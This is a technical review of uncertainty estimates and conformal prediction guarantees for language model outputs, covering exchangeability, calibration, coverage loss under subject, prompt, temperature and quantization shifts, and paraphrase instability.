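# Uncertainty estimates and reliability guarantees for language model outputs

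## What a reliability guarantee says and what it assumes

Uncertainty quantification is the study of how likely predictions are to be wrong. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a difficult case because their text reads equally well whether or not it is true. They write by drawing at random from a learned probability distribution. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025), a review for statisticians, begins with the consequence that they can make any kind of mistake and, by default, come with no guarantee of correctness.

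A statistical guarantee is a proven statement about a rate, for example that at least 90% of the answer sets a system produces will contain the correct answer. The proof assumes that the test cases and the cases the system later meets come from one fixed source. This assumption is hard to meet with language models, because users ask new kinds of questions and developers change prompts and settings. Often there is also no single wording that counts as the correct answer. In practice, one usually has to work out which guarantees still hold, and for which cases.

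### From a prompt to a sampled answer

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("encoded" might become "en", "code" and "d"). It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which add information from the rest of the text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. A matrix converts the final list into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the model's probabilities for the next token. These are positive and sum to one. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random, often after a "temperature" setting has sharpened or flattened the probabilities.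 The program adds the token to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12, so an answer can have a low probability just because it is long. The probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of the capital of France, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct but use different tokens. If a model divided its probability evenly among those three strings, each would get only a third, even though the model would be certain to name Paris.

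Adding up the probabilities of all the strings that mean "Paris" gives the probability that the model will output that answer. This is different from the probability that the answer is right. A model that has learned a popular misconception from its training text may repeat it in nearly every sample.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, trace the confusion to the difference between estimating how often strings occur in text and producing a good response, which can call for conflicting probabilities. A common error should get the probability with which people write it if the goal is to estimate frequency, but almost none if the goal is a good response. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model write out a probability as part of its answer. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophy paper, also separates next-token probabilities from strength of belief, but proposes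 inferring the second from the first by asking the model whether a claim is true and reading off the probability of "yes". That seems reasonable as a measure of confidence, but neither proposal ensures that claims given a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

A system's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. In Rudner and Toner's example of a system that reads eye scans, eight in ten of the images given an 80% chance of disease should show disease. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated confidence and the observed frequency. Calibration is worth having, but it isn't enough to make a system useful. If 30% of a clinic's patients have the disease, a system that gives every patient a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor tell which patients have it.

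### What "the same source" means

The strong version of the assumption is that cases are independent draws from one distribution. A given question's chance of coming up is then the same on every draw, and knowing one question gives no information about the next. Conformal prediction, a method that many guarantees for language models build on, needs only a weaker property called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally defines a sequence as exchangeable if its items are equally likely to appear in any order. Each case, old or new, is then equally likely to come last.

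Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but draws can be exchangeable without being independent. For example, 20 questions drawn without replacement from a bank of 100 are exchangeable but dependent, because no question can come up twice. The same is true if a single coin toss decides whether all 20 questions come from an easy exam or a hard one. An easy first question makes an easy second one more likely, yet every ordering of the 20 is equally probable. The questions are not exchangeable if the first 19 come from the easy exam and the twentieth comes from the hard one.

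Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, warn that exchangeability is unrealistic in many language applications because generated text depends on what came before it. Whole questions can be exchangeable even though the tokens within an answer are not, which is a reason to treat each question and its answer as a single case.

### Split conformal prediction with 19 cases

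Conformal prediction returns a set of answers where an ordinary system returns one. The promise concerns coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer. In the split version, which is the most common, the cases that set the threshold are separate from the data that trained the model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, fit the procedure into a few lines of code. For multiple-choice questions with four options and an error target of 10%, it goes like this:

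1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse a candidate answer fits the model's output. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to that option.
2. Collect a calibration set, here 19 questions with known correct answers that played no part in training the model or choosing the score.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of the 19 questions, and sort the scores.
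4. Take the 18th smallest score as the threshold.
5. For a new question, compute the score of every option and keep each option whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 to the four options of a new question. The options' scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, so the answer set contains the first two.

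For n calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The added 1 counts the new case, and leaving it out lowers coverage substantially when the calibration set is small. With ten cases and a 90% target, leaving it out selects the ninth smallest score, which gives coverage of only 9/11, about 82%.

The proof uses only the ranks of 20 scores, the 19 calibration scores and the score of the new question's correct answer. If no two are equal, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It is at or below the threshold exactly when at most 17 calibration scores are smaller than it, which means that its rank is 18 or lower. The correct answer is therefore in the set with probability 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise that probability, which is why the guarantee is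 "at least 18/20".

The argument assumes nothing about the model. A terrible model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are large and useless. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, the sets become random samples of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the coverage target.

Reliability guarantees appeal to statisticians largely because they don't depend on what happens inside the model. Su (2025) argues in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* that language models are too large, and their workable designs too varied, for anyone to derive their behaviour from first principles. Researchers must therefore study inputs and outputs, and Su considers conformal prediction particularly suited to this. Su expects the statistical work on language models to form a "mosaic" of specialised topics with no single underlying theory. Dobriban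 describes statistical methods as "tunable wrappers" around a model, which an operator sets to an explicit error budget, but concedes that they are mainly in the research phase and that mainstream products usually don't use them.

Dobriban's worked example shows that what a guarantee covers depends on what the score measures. It applies the same rank argument to abstention, where a system declines to answer if some risk score is too high. The resulting guarantee limits how often the system declines, but not how often the answers it gives are wrong. The proof still holds when the system samples its answers randomly, provided that it samples its calibration answers in the same way as its later ones.

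### The luck of the calibration draw

The 90% is an average over the random draw of both the new question and the 19 calibration questions. An operator, however, has only one calibration set and must use the threshold it produced. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) studies coverage for a fixed calibration set.

If the draws are independent and there are no ties, the coverage that results from a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. With 19 cases and the 18th score as the threshold, the distribution is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 0.9, the target coverage. Its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) = 0.09/21, so the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points. With 999 cases, the variance is 0.09/1001 and the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point.

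Six and a half points is a large spread. Under Beta(18, 2), about 42% of calibration sets lead to true coverage below 90%, and about 8% lead to coverage below 80%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

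An operator can also ask for a stronger guarantee than average coverage, such as 90% certainty over the calibration draw that coverage is at least 90%. Nineteen cases are too few for this, even with the largest score as the threshold. Coverage is too low if all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of the score distribution, and the chance of that is 0.9 to the 19th power, or about 13.5%. The guarantee requires at least 22 cases. For larger calibration sets, Vovk gives a simple but crude method, which reduces the error target by the square root of ln(1/δ)/(2n), where n is the number of cases and δ is the acceptable chance of a bad draw. With 999 cases and δ at 10%, the reduction is 3.4 percentage points, so the operator would aim for 6.6% error to be 90% sure of staying under 10%.

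These results need independent draws, not just exchangeable ones. For example, if we pick one question at random from a pool of exactly 20 as the new case and calibrate on the other 19, the cases are exchangeable and the 90% guarantee holds. But the 19 calibration questions determine which question is left, and its answer set either contains the correct answer or does not, so coverage given the calibration set is either 100% or zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the general point that without independence, the calibration scores need not settle near the true score distribution.

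### Averages and individual questions

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases, even when the calibration set is very large. Suppose four fifths of the questions put to a system are everyday ones, with 95% coverage, and the remaining fifth concern drug interactions, with 70% coverage. The average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90, so a 90% guarantee still holds, but a pharmacist who asks only about drug interactions gets 70% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example with two groups of people, in which the prediction sets always cover the 90% majority and never cover the 10% minority.

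A conditional guarantee holds within a stated group. An operator who names the groups in advance can easily get one by sorting the calibration cases by group and computing a separate threshold for each. The rank proof then applies within every group, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, and still needs only exchangeability. However, each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. For a 10% error target, a group with fewer than nine has too few scores for the required rank to exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every option.

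No method can usefully extend the 90% guarantee from ever smaller groups to each individual question without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. It also explains that people want the stronger guarantee because a marginal one can hold even when whole subgroups of patients receive inaccurate predictions.

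Suppose a method achieves 90% coverage for every input, whatever the source of the data. Pick any input x that has zero probability under the original source, and any answer y, however absurd. Now alter the source so that, with some minute probability, it emits x paired with y. Under the altered source, y is the correct answer whenever x appears, so the method must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But a calibration set from the altered source will almost certainly look just like one from the original, so the method must also include y at least 90% of the time under the original source. Since y was arbitrary, the same is true of every possible answer. With four options, the sets must therefore contain at least 3.6 options on average. Listing all four options 90% of the time and none otherwise would do equally well, without a model or any data.

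The theorem strictly concerns inputs with zero probability of occurring exactly, such as a precise measurement on a continuous scale. Prompts are strings of discrete tokens and can recur. Vovk notes that when an input recurs often enough, a method can calibrate on that input alone and still give small sets. This exception probably helps very little with language models, because most prompts of any length are new. The planted-answer argument applies nearly unchanged to a prompt so rare that the calibration set will almost certainly miss it. Assumptions about how similar questions behave can support stronger guarantees, but those guarantees then depend on the assumptions being right.

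### What has to stay fixed

The rank proof depends on the new score being exchangeable with the calibration scores. Calibration and use must therefore share the same source of questions, the same process for turning a question into scores, and the same rule for judging an answer correct.

A change in the questions, usually called distribution shift, is the familiar kind of failure. Rudner and Toner write that the assumption often fails, that the failure is often impossible to detect, and that the assumption would fail in all of their example applications, which are where people most want uncertainty estimates. This may be too pessimistic as a general verdict. A company that picks its calibration questions at random from last week's traffic comes reasonably close to meeting the assumption, at least until its users start asking about something else.

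The scores can also change when the questions do not, because the probabilities a model gives for the same question can depend on the prompt, the surrounding context and the sampling settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) treats this as a distinct way for exchangeability to fail, since the task has not changed. A subtler version arises during development, when someone tries ten prompts on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest answer sets. This fits the scores to those particular cases, and a new question will tend to score worse. The score must therefore be chosen before looking at the calibration data.

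A reliability guarantee depends on the rule for judging answers correct, which Liang and colleagues observe that papers on uncertainty often leave implicit. Some papers count only an exact match with a reference answer, while others accept anything with the same meaning, and readers then see the results side by side. Under exact match, "$0.10" is wrong when the reference says "10 cents". If an operator calibrates a threshold under the lenient rule, the guarantee does not extend to the strict one. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the correct answer is a letter. If coverage on them is still far below the guaranteed level after a large and careful calibration, the cause must be the questions or the scores.

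## Multiple-choice questions from a subject the model was not calibrated on

Because exam questions are sorted by subject, researchers can easily change the questions while keeping everything else fixed. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) calibrated a model on one subject and tested it on another. The 90% coverage guarantee depended on questions from the two subjects being exchangeable.

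Kumar and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in early 2023, on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They used 16 subjects from computer science, medicine and business. Each prompt contained one solved example followed by the new question. They took the model's logits for the letters A to D, applied the softmax to those four alone, and averaged the probabilities over ten prompts with different solved examples. The nonconformity score was again one minus the probability. They randomly split each subject's questions in half 100 times, each time using one half to set the threshold.

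When the calibration and test questions came from the same subject, coverage was close to 90%. When the threshold was calibrated on high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was about 83%. Coverage stayed closer to 90% across related subjects such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and high school biology.

The 83% is weak evidence by itself. Each of the two subjects has only 100 questions, so chance can easily move the measured coverage by four points, and averaging over splits of the same questions doesn't remove that error. It also covers only one of the 240 possible ordered pairs of subjects.

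LLaMA-13B is also very weak by current standards, which probably made the drop look smaller. Its answer sets contained an average of 3.2 of the four options for high school computer science and 3.7 for formal logic. Sets of 3.2 options picked at random would have 80% coverage, so coverage had little room to fall. A better model that does well on the calibration subject gets a low threshold and small sets, and its coverage can then fall sharply on a hard subject.

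In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much larger failures with newer models. They used up to 500 questions per subject from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark with up to ten options per question. When they calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on psychology with an error target of 28%, its answer sets missed the correct answer for 83% of math questions. The target was this lenient because they scored each option by how often it appeared among 50 sampled answers, and in the worst subject the correct letter never appeared for about 27% of the questions. When they calibrated a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on biology with a 20% target, its answer sets missed the correct answer for 56% of chemistry questions.

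### How far coverage can fall

Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two subjects' score distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is zero if they are identical and one if they never overlap. If 20% of one subject's scores and 45% of the other's are above 0.7, the distance is at least 0.25.

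To derive the bound, we assume that the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution and that the new score is an independent draw from another, at distance d from the first. For any fixed threshold, the set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the threshold. The probability of this event differs by at most d between the two distributions. Because this holds for every threshold the calibration set might produce, it also holds on average over calibration sets. By the rank proof, average coverage in the old subject is at least 1 − α, so average coverage in the new subject is at least 1 − α − d. With a 90% target and a distance of 0.07, average coverage is at least 83%.

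The actual loss of coverage can be smaller, since the distance allows for the worst possible event. If the new subject is easier, coverage rises above 90% and the sets are larger than necessary.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound that needs neither independence nor a common source for the calibration cases. They compare the whole list of scores with the same list after swapping the new case and one calibration case. Because this bound assumes less, it can give a loss nearly twice as large as the simple bound when the cases are independent.

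Both bounds can use the distance between score distributions instead of the distance between question distributions. Anatomy questions are easy to tell from computer science questions, so the distance between their distributions is close to one, and a bound based on it would be useless. The scores are single numbers, and their distributions can be similar even if the questions have nothing in common. The same reasoning applies when the scores change but the questions don't, a problem that *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* studies.

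An operator can't measure the distance without correct answers from the new subject, and someone who has enough of those can recalibrate instead. The bound is more useful for finding a minimum distance from an observed error rate. An error rate of 83% against a target of 28% means that the distance between the psychology and math scores was at least 0.55.

### Reweighting when the mix of subjects is known

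Sometimes the subjects stay the same and only their proportions change. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are history and 20% are physics, while users ask about each equally often. If the threshold covers 94% of history answers and 74% of physics answers, coverage is 90% on the calibration questions but 84% on users' questions.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) correct for this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* by weighting each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, the probability of its question in use divided by its probability during calibration. History cases get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and physics cases get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is the first score at which the weights, added up from the smallest score, reach 90% of the total. The total includes the new question's weight, placed on an infinite score because its true score is unknown. With 800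 history and 200 physics cases, the calibration weights add up to 1,000. A new physics question brings the total to 1,002.5, so the running sum must reach 902.25.

The ordinary rank proof works because each of the 1,001 cases is equally likely to be the new one. After the change in proportions, a physics case is four times as likely to be the new one as a history case, so the weighted proof gives it four times the weight.

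Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections. They created the shift themselves, so they knew the correct weights. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%, but it varied more from split to split because a few heavily weighted cases determined much of the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of cases as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the history and physics example, the 1,000 cases have an effective number of 1,000²/1,562.5, or about 640.

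Rare subjects make the loss of information harder to judge. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small group becomes about 21 times as common, while the weights on the other groups hardly change. A bound based only on the largest weight treats the whole calibration set as if it were about 21 times smaller.

The proof assumes that the ratio is correct and that the relation between questions and answers stays the same. In the example, this means the history questions in use must resemble those in the calibration set, and likewise for physics. The guarantee is still marginal, so physics coverage can stay below 90%. If every question has a subject label, a separate threshold for each subject is usually better, because this works for any mix of subjects and 200 physics cases are enough to set one. Weighting is more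 useful when there are no clean groups or when some groups are very small. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang and Karimireddy, 2024) addresses the harder case in which the mixture in use is unknown.

Neither weighting nor separate thresholds can help with a subject that is absent from the calibration set. If the set has no chemistry questions, it has no chemistry scores to weight, and the likelihood ratio for a chemistry question is infinite. The calibration data would look the same whether the model was excellent at chemistry or bad at it. Without an assumption linking chemistry to the other subjects, the only safe answer set includes every option.

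Barber and colleagues also use weights, but their method is for changes that nobody can describe exactly. The weights must be fixed in advance, for example by multiplying a case's weight by 0.99 for every later case. The new case then has a weight of 1, and a case from 100 questions ago has a weight of about 0.37. This reduces the influence of old cases that no longer resemble current ones. The full 90% guarantee still holds if nothing has changed. Otherwise, the guarantee falls short of 90% by an amount that depends on how much the distribution has changed, which is unknown. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

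### Estimating the weights for free-text prompts

Nobody knows how likely a particular free-text prompt is, either in calibration or in use. The usual workaround is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from prompts in use, then convert its output into a ratio of the two probabilities, which serves as the prompt's weight. If the classifier trained on equal numbers of both and gives a prompt a 75% probability of coming from use, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. But text has so many features that a good classifier can separate two subjects almost perfectly. Nearly all calibration cases then get weights close to zero, the new prompt gets a very large one, and the answer set includes every option.

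One alternative is to weight calibration cases by their similarity to the new case. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, do this for individual tokens in translation and text generation. At each step, they find the 100 stored states from calibration texts that are most similar to the model's current internal state. Closer states get larger weights, and the weighted scores determine the set of tokens from which the model samples next.

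For German-to-English translation with a 90% target, coverage was about 83% with a 400-million-parameter model, whose sets contained 17% of the vocabulary, and 89% with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, whose sets contained 25%. An earlier conformal method had over 99% coverage, but only by including at least 94% of the vocabulary. In a test with a real shift, from Wikipedia to general web text, the similarity method's coverage was 94% to 95%. Ulmer and colleagues measured coverage by feeding in the reference text and checking whether each next token in that text was in the set, which is only weak evidence of whether a freely generated translation is right. They also acknowledge that their weights depend on the data, which the original proof by Barber and colleagues does not allow.

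Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, allow for such weights in their proof and again work with whole questions. Their method, DS-CP, needs labelled calibration questions and a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject. An embedding model turns each question into a list of 384 numbers, and questions with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier then estimates the likelihood ratios from these lists, so calibration questions that resemble the new batch count for more. To keep the new question's weight from becoming too large, DS-CP replaces it with the largest weight in the calibration set. The method uses one threshold for the whole batch.

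The experiment used 10,000 MMLU questions in 17 subject groups, with six options each, and 16 open models of the Llama 2 and Mistral 7B generation. Calibrating on each subject and testing on every other gave 272 ordered pairs. Under ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs had coverage below 90%. DS-CP raised median coverage for all 16 models and left fewer pairs far below the target, but its prediction sets were modestly larger.

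Lin and colleagues argue that DS-CP adapts to the shift, because it helped most where ordinary conformal prediction did worst. It is not clear that this follows, because raising every threshold by the same amount would also tend to help the worst pairs most. A pair that already has 99% coverage can gain only one point. A more convincing comparison would give ordinary conformal prediction a stricter target, chosen so that its average set size matched that of DS-CP.

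Some of the improvement may come from DS-CP including more options when the weights are very uneven, because it then puts more of the total weight on the infinite score. If the calibration set has an effective size of 25 cases, the infinite score gets between about 4% and 17% of the weight. With a 90% target, any share above 10% forces every option into the set. Including more options is sensible when there is little relevant data, but it can be done without information about which answers are more likely to be right.

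The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 90% minus a weighted average of total variation distances, which are as hard to measure here as before. It requires that the weights do not depend on the new questions' answers, and that the weight on the infinite score is at least as large as any calibration weight. To show that the loss in coverage is small, Lin and colleagues add stronger assumptions. The scores must be independent given the embeddings, questions with the same embedding must have the same score distribution in both subjects, and that distribution must change only gradually between nearby embeddings. The last assumption could easily fail for two exam questions that differ by the word "not", which may have similar embeddings but very different scores. There is good evidence that DS-CP improves coverage on MMLU, but no proof that it achieves 90% coverage on a new subject.

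### Declining questions that look unfamiliar

An operator can also abstain on questions that do not resemble the calibration set. SConU, the method of Wang and colleagues, tests each new question using the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the options. It computes a p-value by counting the calibration questions with at least as much entropy as the new one, adding one, and dividing by the number of calibration questions plus one. If nine of 499 calibration questions have at least as much entropy, the p-value is 10/500, or 0.02. A low p-value means that the model is unusually uncertain about the new question, and the system declines to answer if the p-value is at or below a cutoff.

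In the psychology-to-math example, this reduced the error rate from 83% to 15%, well under the 28% target. But the 15% applies only to the math questions that passed the test. Wang and colleagues set the cutoff equal to the error target, so a 28% target means rejecting about 28% of questions even when the subject hasn't changed. Removing the most uncertain questions would normally lower the error rate anyway.

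A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if its answer set contains the correct answer. It kept errors within the target in the cross-subject tests where the basic version sometimes exceeded it. Leaving questions out of the count can only lower the p-value, so SConU-Pro declines at least as many questions as the basic version, and often more. Wang and colleagues' claim that the cutoff still limits how many ordinary questions the system declines therefore can't be right in general.

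A question can pass the test without being exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The entropy is the same whether the first or second option is correct, but the correct answer's nonconformity score is 0.10 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is most serious in subjects where a model gives wrong answers high probability. A model that has memorised some benchmark questions can also appear more familiar with a subject than it is.

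They suggest running several tests with different measures of uncertainty and declining to answer if any of them flags the question. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, in *Polysemantic Dropout*, instead measure how stable a specialised model's output is when some of its internal units are switched off. Such tests may catch unfamiliar questions that entropy misses, but none of them checks whether the answer is correct, so a confident wrong answer to a familiar-looking question can pass them all.

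## The same questions under a different prompt or serving setup

A score shift is a change in a model's scores on the same questions. A new prompt template, extra text in the context, a different temperature, lower-precision weights, or a new model version can cause one. Reweighting the calibration questions can't correct the shift, because each question is still as likely to come up as before. The rank proof fails even so. For example, if every calibration score were 0 and every later score were 1, the threshold would be 0 and coverage would be zero.

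Temperature is a simple example, because the softmax divides the logits by the temperature before exponentiating them. Suppose a question has two options and the correct one's logit is 1 lower than the other's. The correct option's probability is 1/(1 + e^(1/T)), which is 0.38 at temperature 2 and 0.12 at temperature 0.5. If the operator calibrated at temperature 2 and keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3, the prediction set includes the correct option at temperature 2 but not at 0.5. If the correct option's logit is instead 1 higher, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 raises its probability from 0.62 to 0.88.

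Context can have a similar effect. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated conformal prediction for 90% coverage on models answering alone. Coverage fell to 74% when the models read wrong answers presented as coming from other models.

### Twelve configurations of the same model

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser measured how much coverage depends on serving settings. They tested eight small open models (about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice exams. The task in DBpedia-14 is to identify the category of an encyclopedia entry, and the task in MobileActions is to identify the phone function that a request needs.

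Each model ran in 12 configurations, which combined three number formats (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory but rounds them more. The prompt template, answer options and data splits stayed the same. The nonconformity score was again one minus the option's probability, and the coverage target was 90%.

The table shows average coverage over the eight models when they ran at 4-bit and temperature 0.5. For the last column, Doula and Mühlhäuser picked the calibration configuration that gave each model its lowest coverage.

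| Benchmark | Calibrated in the same configuration | Calibrated in one of the other 11, on average | Calibrated in the worst of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The effect was mild on MobileActions, and for some models it was reversed. On DBpedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B had 90.8% coverage with matched calibration and an average of 94.6% with mismatched calibration, but only at low temperature. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four temperatures in use, the model's coverage was 56.7% with mismatched calibration and 22.0% with the worst calibration.

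They offer no theory of which changes raise coverage and which lower it, but the two-option example suggests one. Qwen2.5-7B's matched sets for DBpedia-14 contained 0.92 categories on average, so some were empty. The model was right so often that its sets could reach 90% coverage while leaving out some of its top choices. Most of its correct answers were more probable than the alternatives, and a lower temperature raises the probabilities of such answers. A cut-off calibrated at a low temperature is therefore too strict at a higher one. These models are weak on MMLU-Pro, where many correct answers are less probable than an alternative, and a lower temperature lowers their probabilities.

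Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and number format can each cause the failure without the other. Their averages don't establish this, because they fix one setting in use while the mismatched calibrations still differ in both. Temperature probably causes most of the failure, and an operator with access to the logits can avoid its effect by always computing scores at the same temperature, whatever temperature the system uses to write its answers. This doesn't work when the score is how often an answer appears among samples, because that score depends on the sampling temperature.

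### The largest threshold on the list

If an operator can list the possible configurations but won't know which one is in use, they can use maximum-threshold calibration, which computes a threshold for each configuration and always applies the largest.

This works because, for every configuration on the list, answer sets built with its own threshold contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, by the ordinary rank proof. Raising the threshold can add options to a set but can't remove any, so sets built with the largest threshold also have at least 90% coverage in every configuration. The same guarantee therefore holds for any mixture of configurations on the list. The operator can use the same labelled questions for every configuration, since this argument relies on only one configuration's guarantee at a time.

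How much the prediction sets grow depends on which configuration is in use. At 4-bit and temperature 0.5, the average MMLU-Pro set grew only from 7.1 to 7.5 options, because that configuration's own threshold was usually close to the largest. Averaged over the four temperatures, it grew from 7.1 to 8.9, out of an average of only about 9.5 options per question. CommonsenseQA sets grew from 2.0 to 3.8 of the five options. Coverage was about 97% to 98% in both cases, well above what the operator asked for.

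Pooling the calibration scores from all configurations gives smaller sets, but it guarantees 90% coverage only on average across configurations, and only if their mixture stays the same. On MMLU-Pro, coverage was 68.6% with 4-bit quantization and temperature 0.5. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to infer the configuration from the model's probabilities and apply the largest threshold among the plausible ones. This method splits the allowed error between two steps, and in most of their tests at that setting it produced even larger sets than the maximum threshold.

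### Rephrased questions

Questions can be worded differently and still be exchangeable. If the calibration questions and later questions both come from the same users in their own words, the wording is part of each case. Exchangeability breaks when an operator calibrates on tidy benchmark questions and then serves untidy ones, or changes the prompt template after calibration.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on original and rephrased questions from four benchmarks, with random sampling turned off so that differences would come from wording. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but individual answers changed much more. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly in their original wording and 38.4% by majority vote over all wordings, yet the majority result differed from the original for 13.9%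 of the questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the majority result differed from the original for only 3.1% of the problems, although at least two wordings gave different results for 15.1%.

On SimpleQA, a change from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a difference. Such changes must account for most of the 21.8% reported for Qwen3-1.7B, because it got only about 1% of the questions right.

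Some paraphrases may also have altered the question. On GSM8K, the three newest GPT models and the three largest Qwen3 models all lost between 4.3 and 6.3 points of average accuracy, but recovered most of it by majority vote. A few faulty paraphrases per hundred would produce this pattern, but training on the original wording, which all six models could have seen, might also produce it. Faghih and colleagues filtered the paraphrases with a language model and an entailment test, and report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

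Other measurements suggest that instability of this size is common. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), between 15% and 30% of multiple-choice questions got more than one answer across paraphrases, averaged over models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable change in four models' average choices over 262 rephrased dilemmas, but an average can stay the same when individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

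Coverage is also an average. If rephrasing removes the correct answer from the set for 8% of questions and adds it for another 7%, coverage falls by one percentage point. A high rate of changed answers is therefore a reason to check a coverage guarantee, but it doesn't show that the guarantee has failed.

There is less evidence about stated confidence. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet to rate their confidence on 100 queries, using two wordings of the request. The ratings under the two wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the same threshold would work for both. If one wording lowered every rating by 0.1, the correlation would be perfect, but a rule that accepts answers with confidence above 0.8 would accept fewer of them. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which answers with higher decoding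 confidence were more stable across prompts. If so, a change of wording mostly affects answers that already had low confidence.

### What an average over rephrasings estimates

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.9 under half of its possible wordings and 0.3 under the other half. If we sample many answers to only one wording, our estimate of the model's accuracy will be near 0.9 or 0.3, and more samples won't move it toward 0.6. Averaging over many wordings gives an estimate near 0.6, the probability of a correct answer to a randomly chosen wording. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.09 comes from the choice of wording and 0.15 from sampling the answer.

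Most methods that compare repeated answers miss the uncertainty that comes from the prompt's wording. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) divide the sources of uncertainty into the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding. Only a few of these methods in their survey also vary the input.

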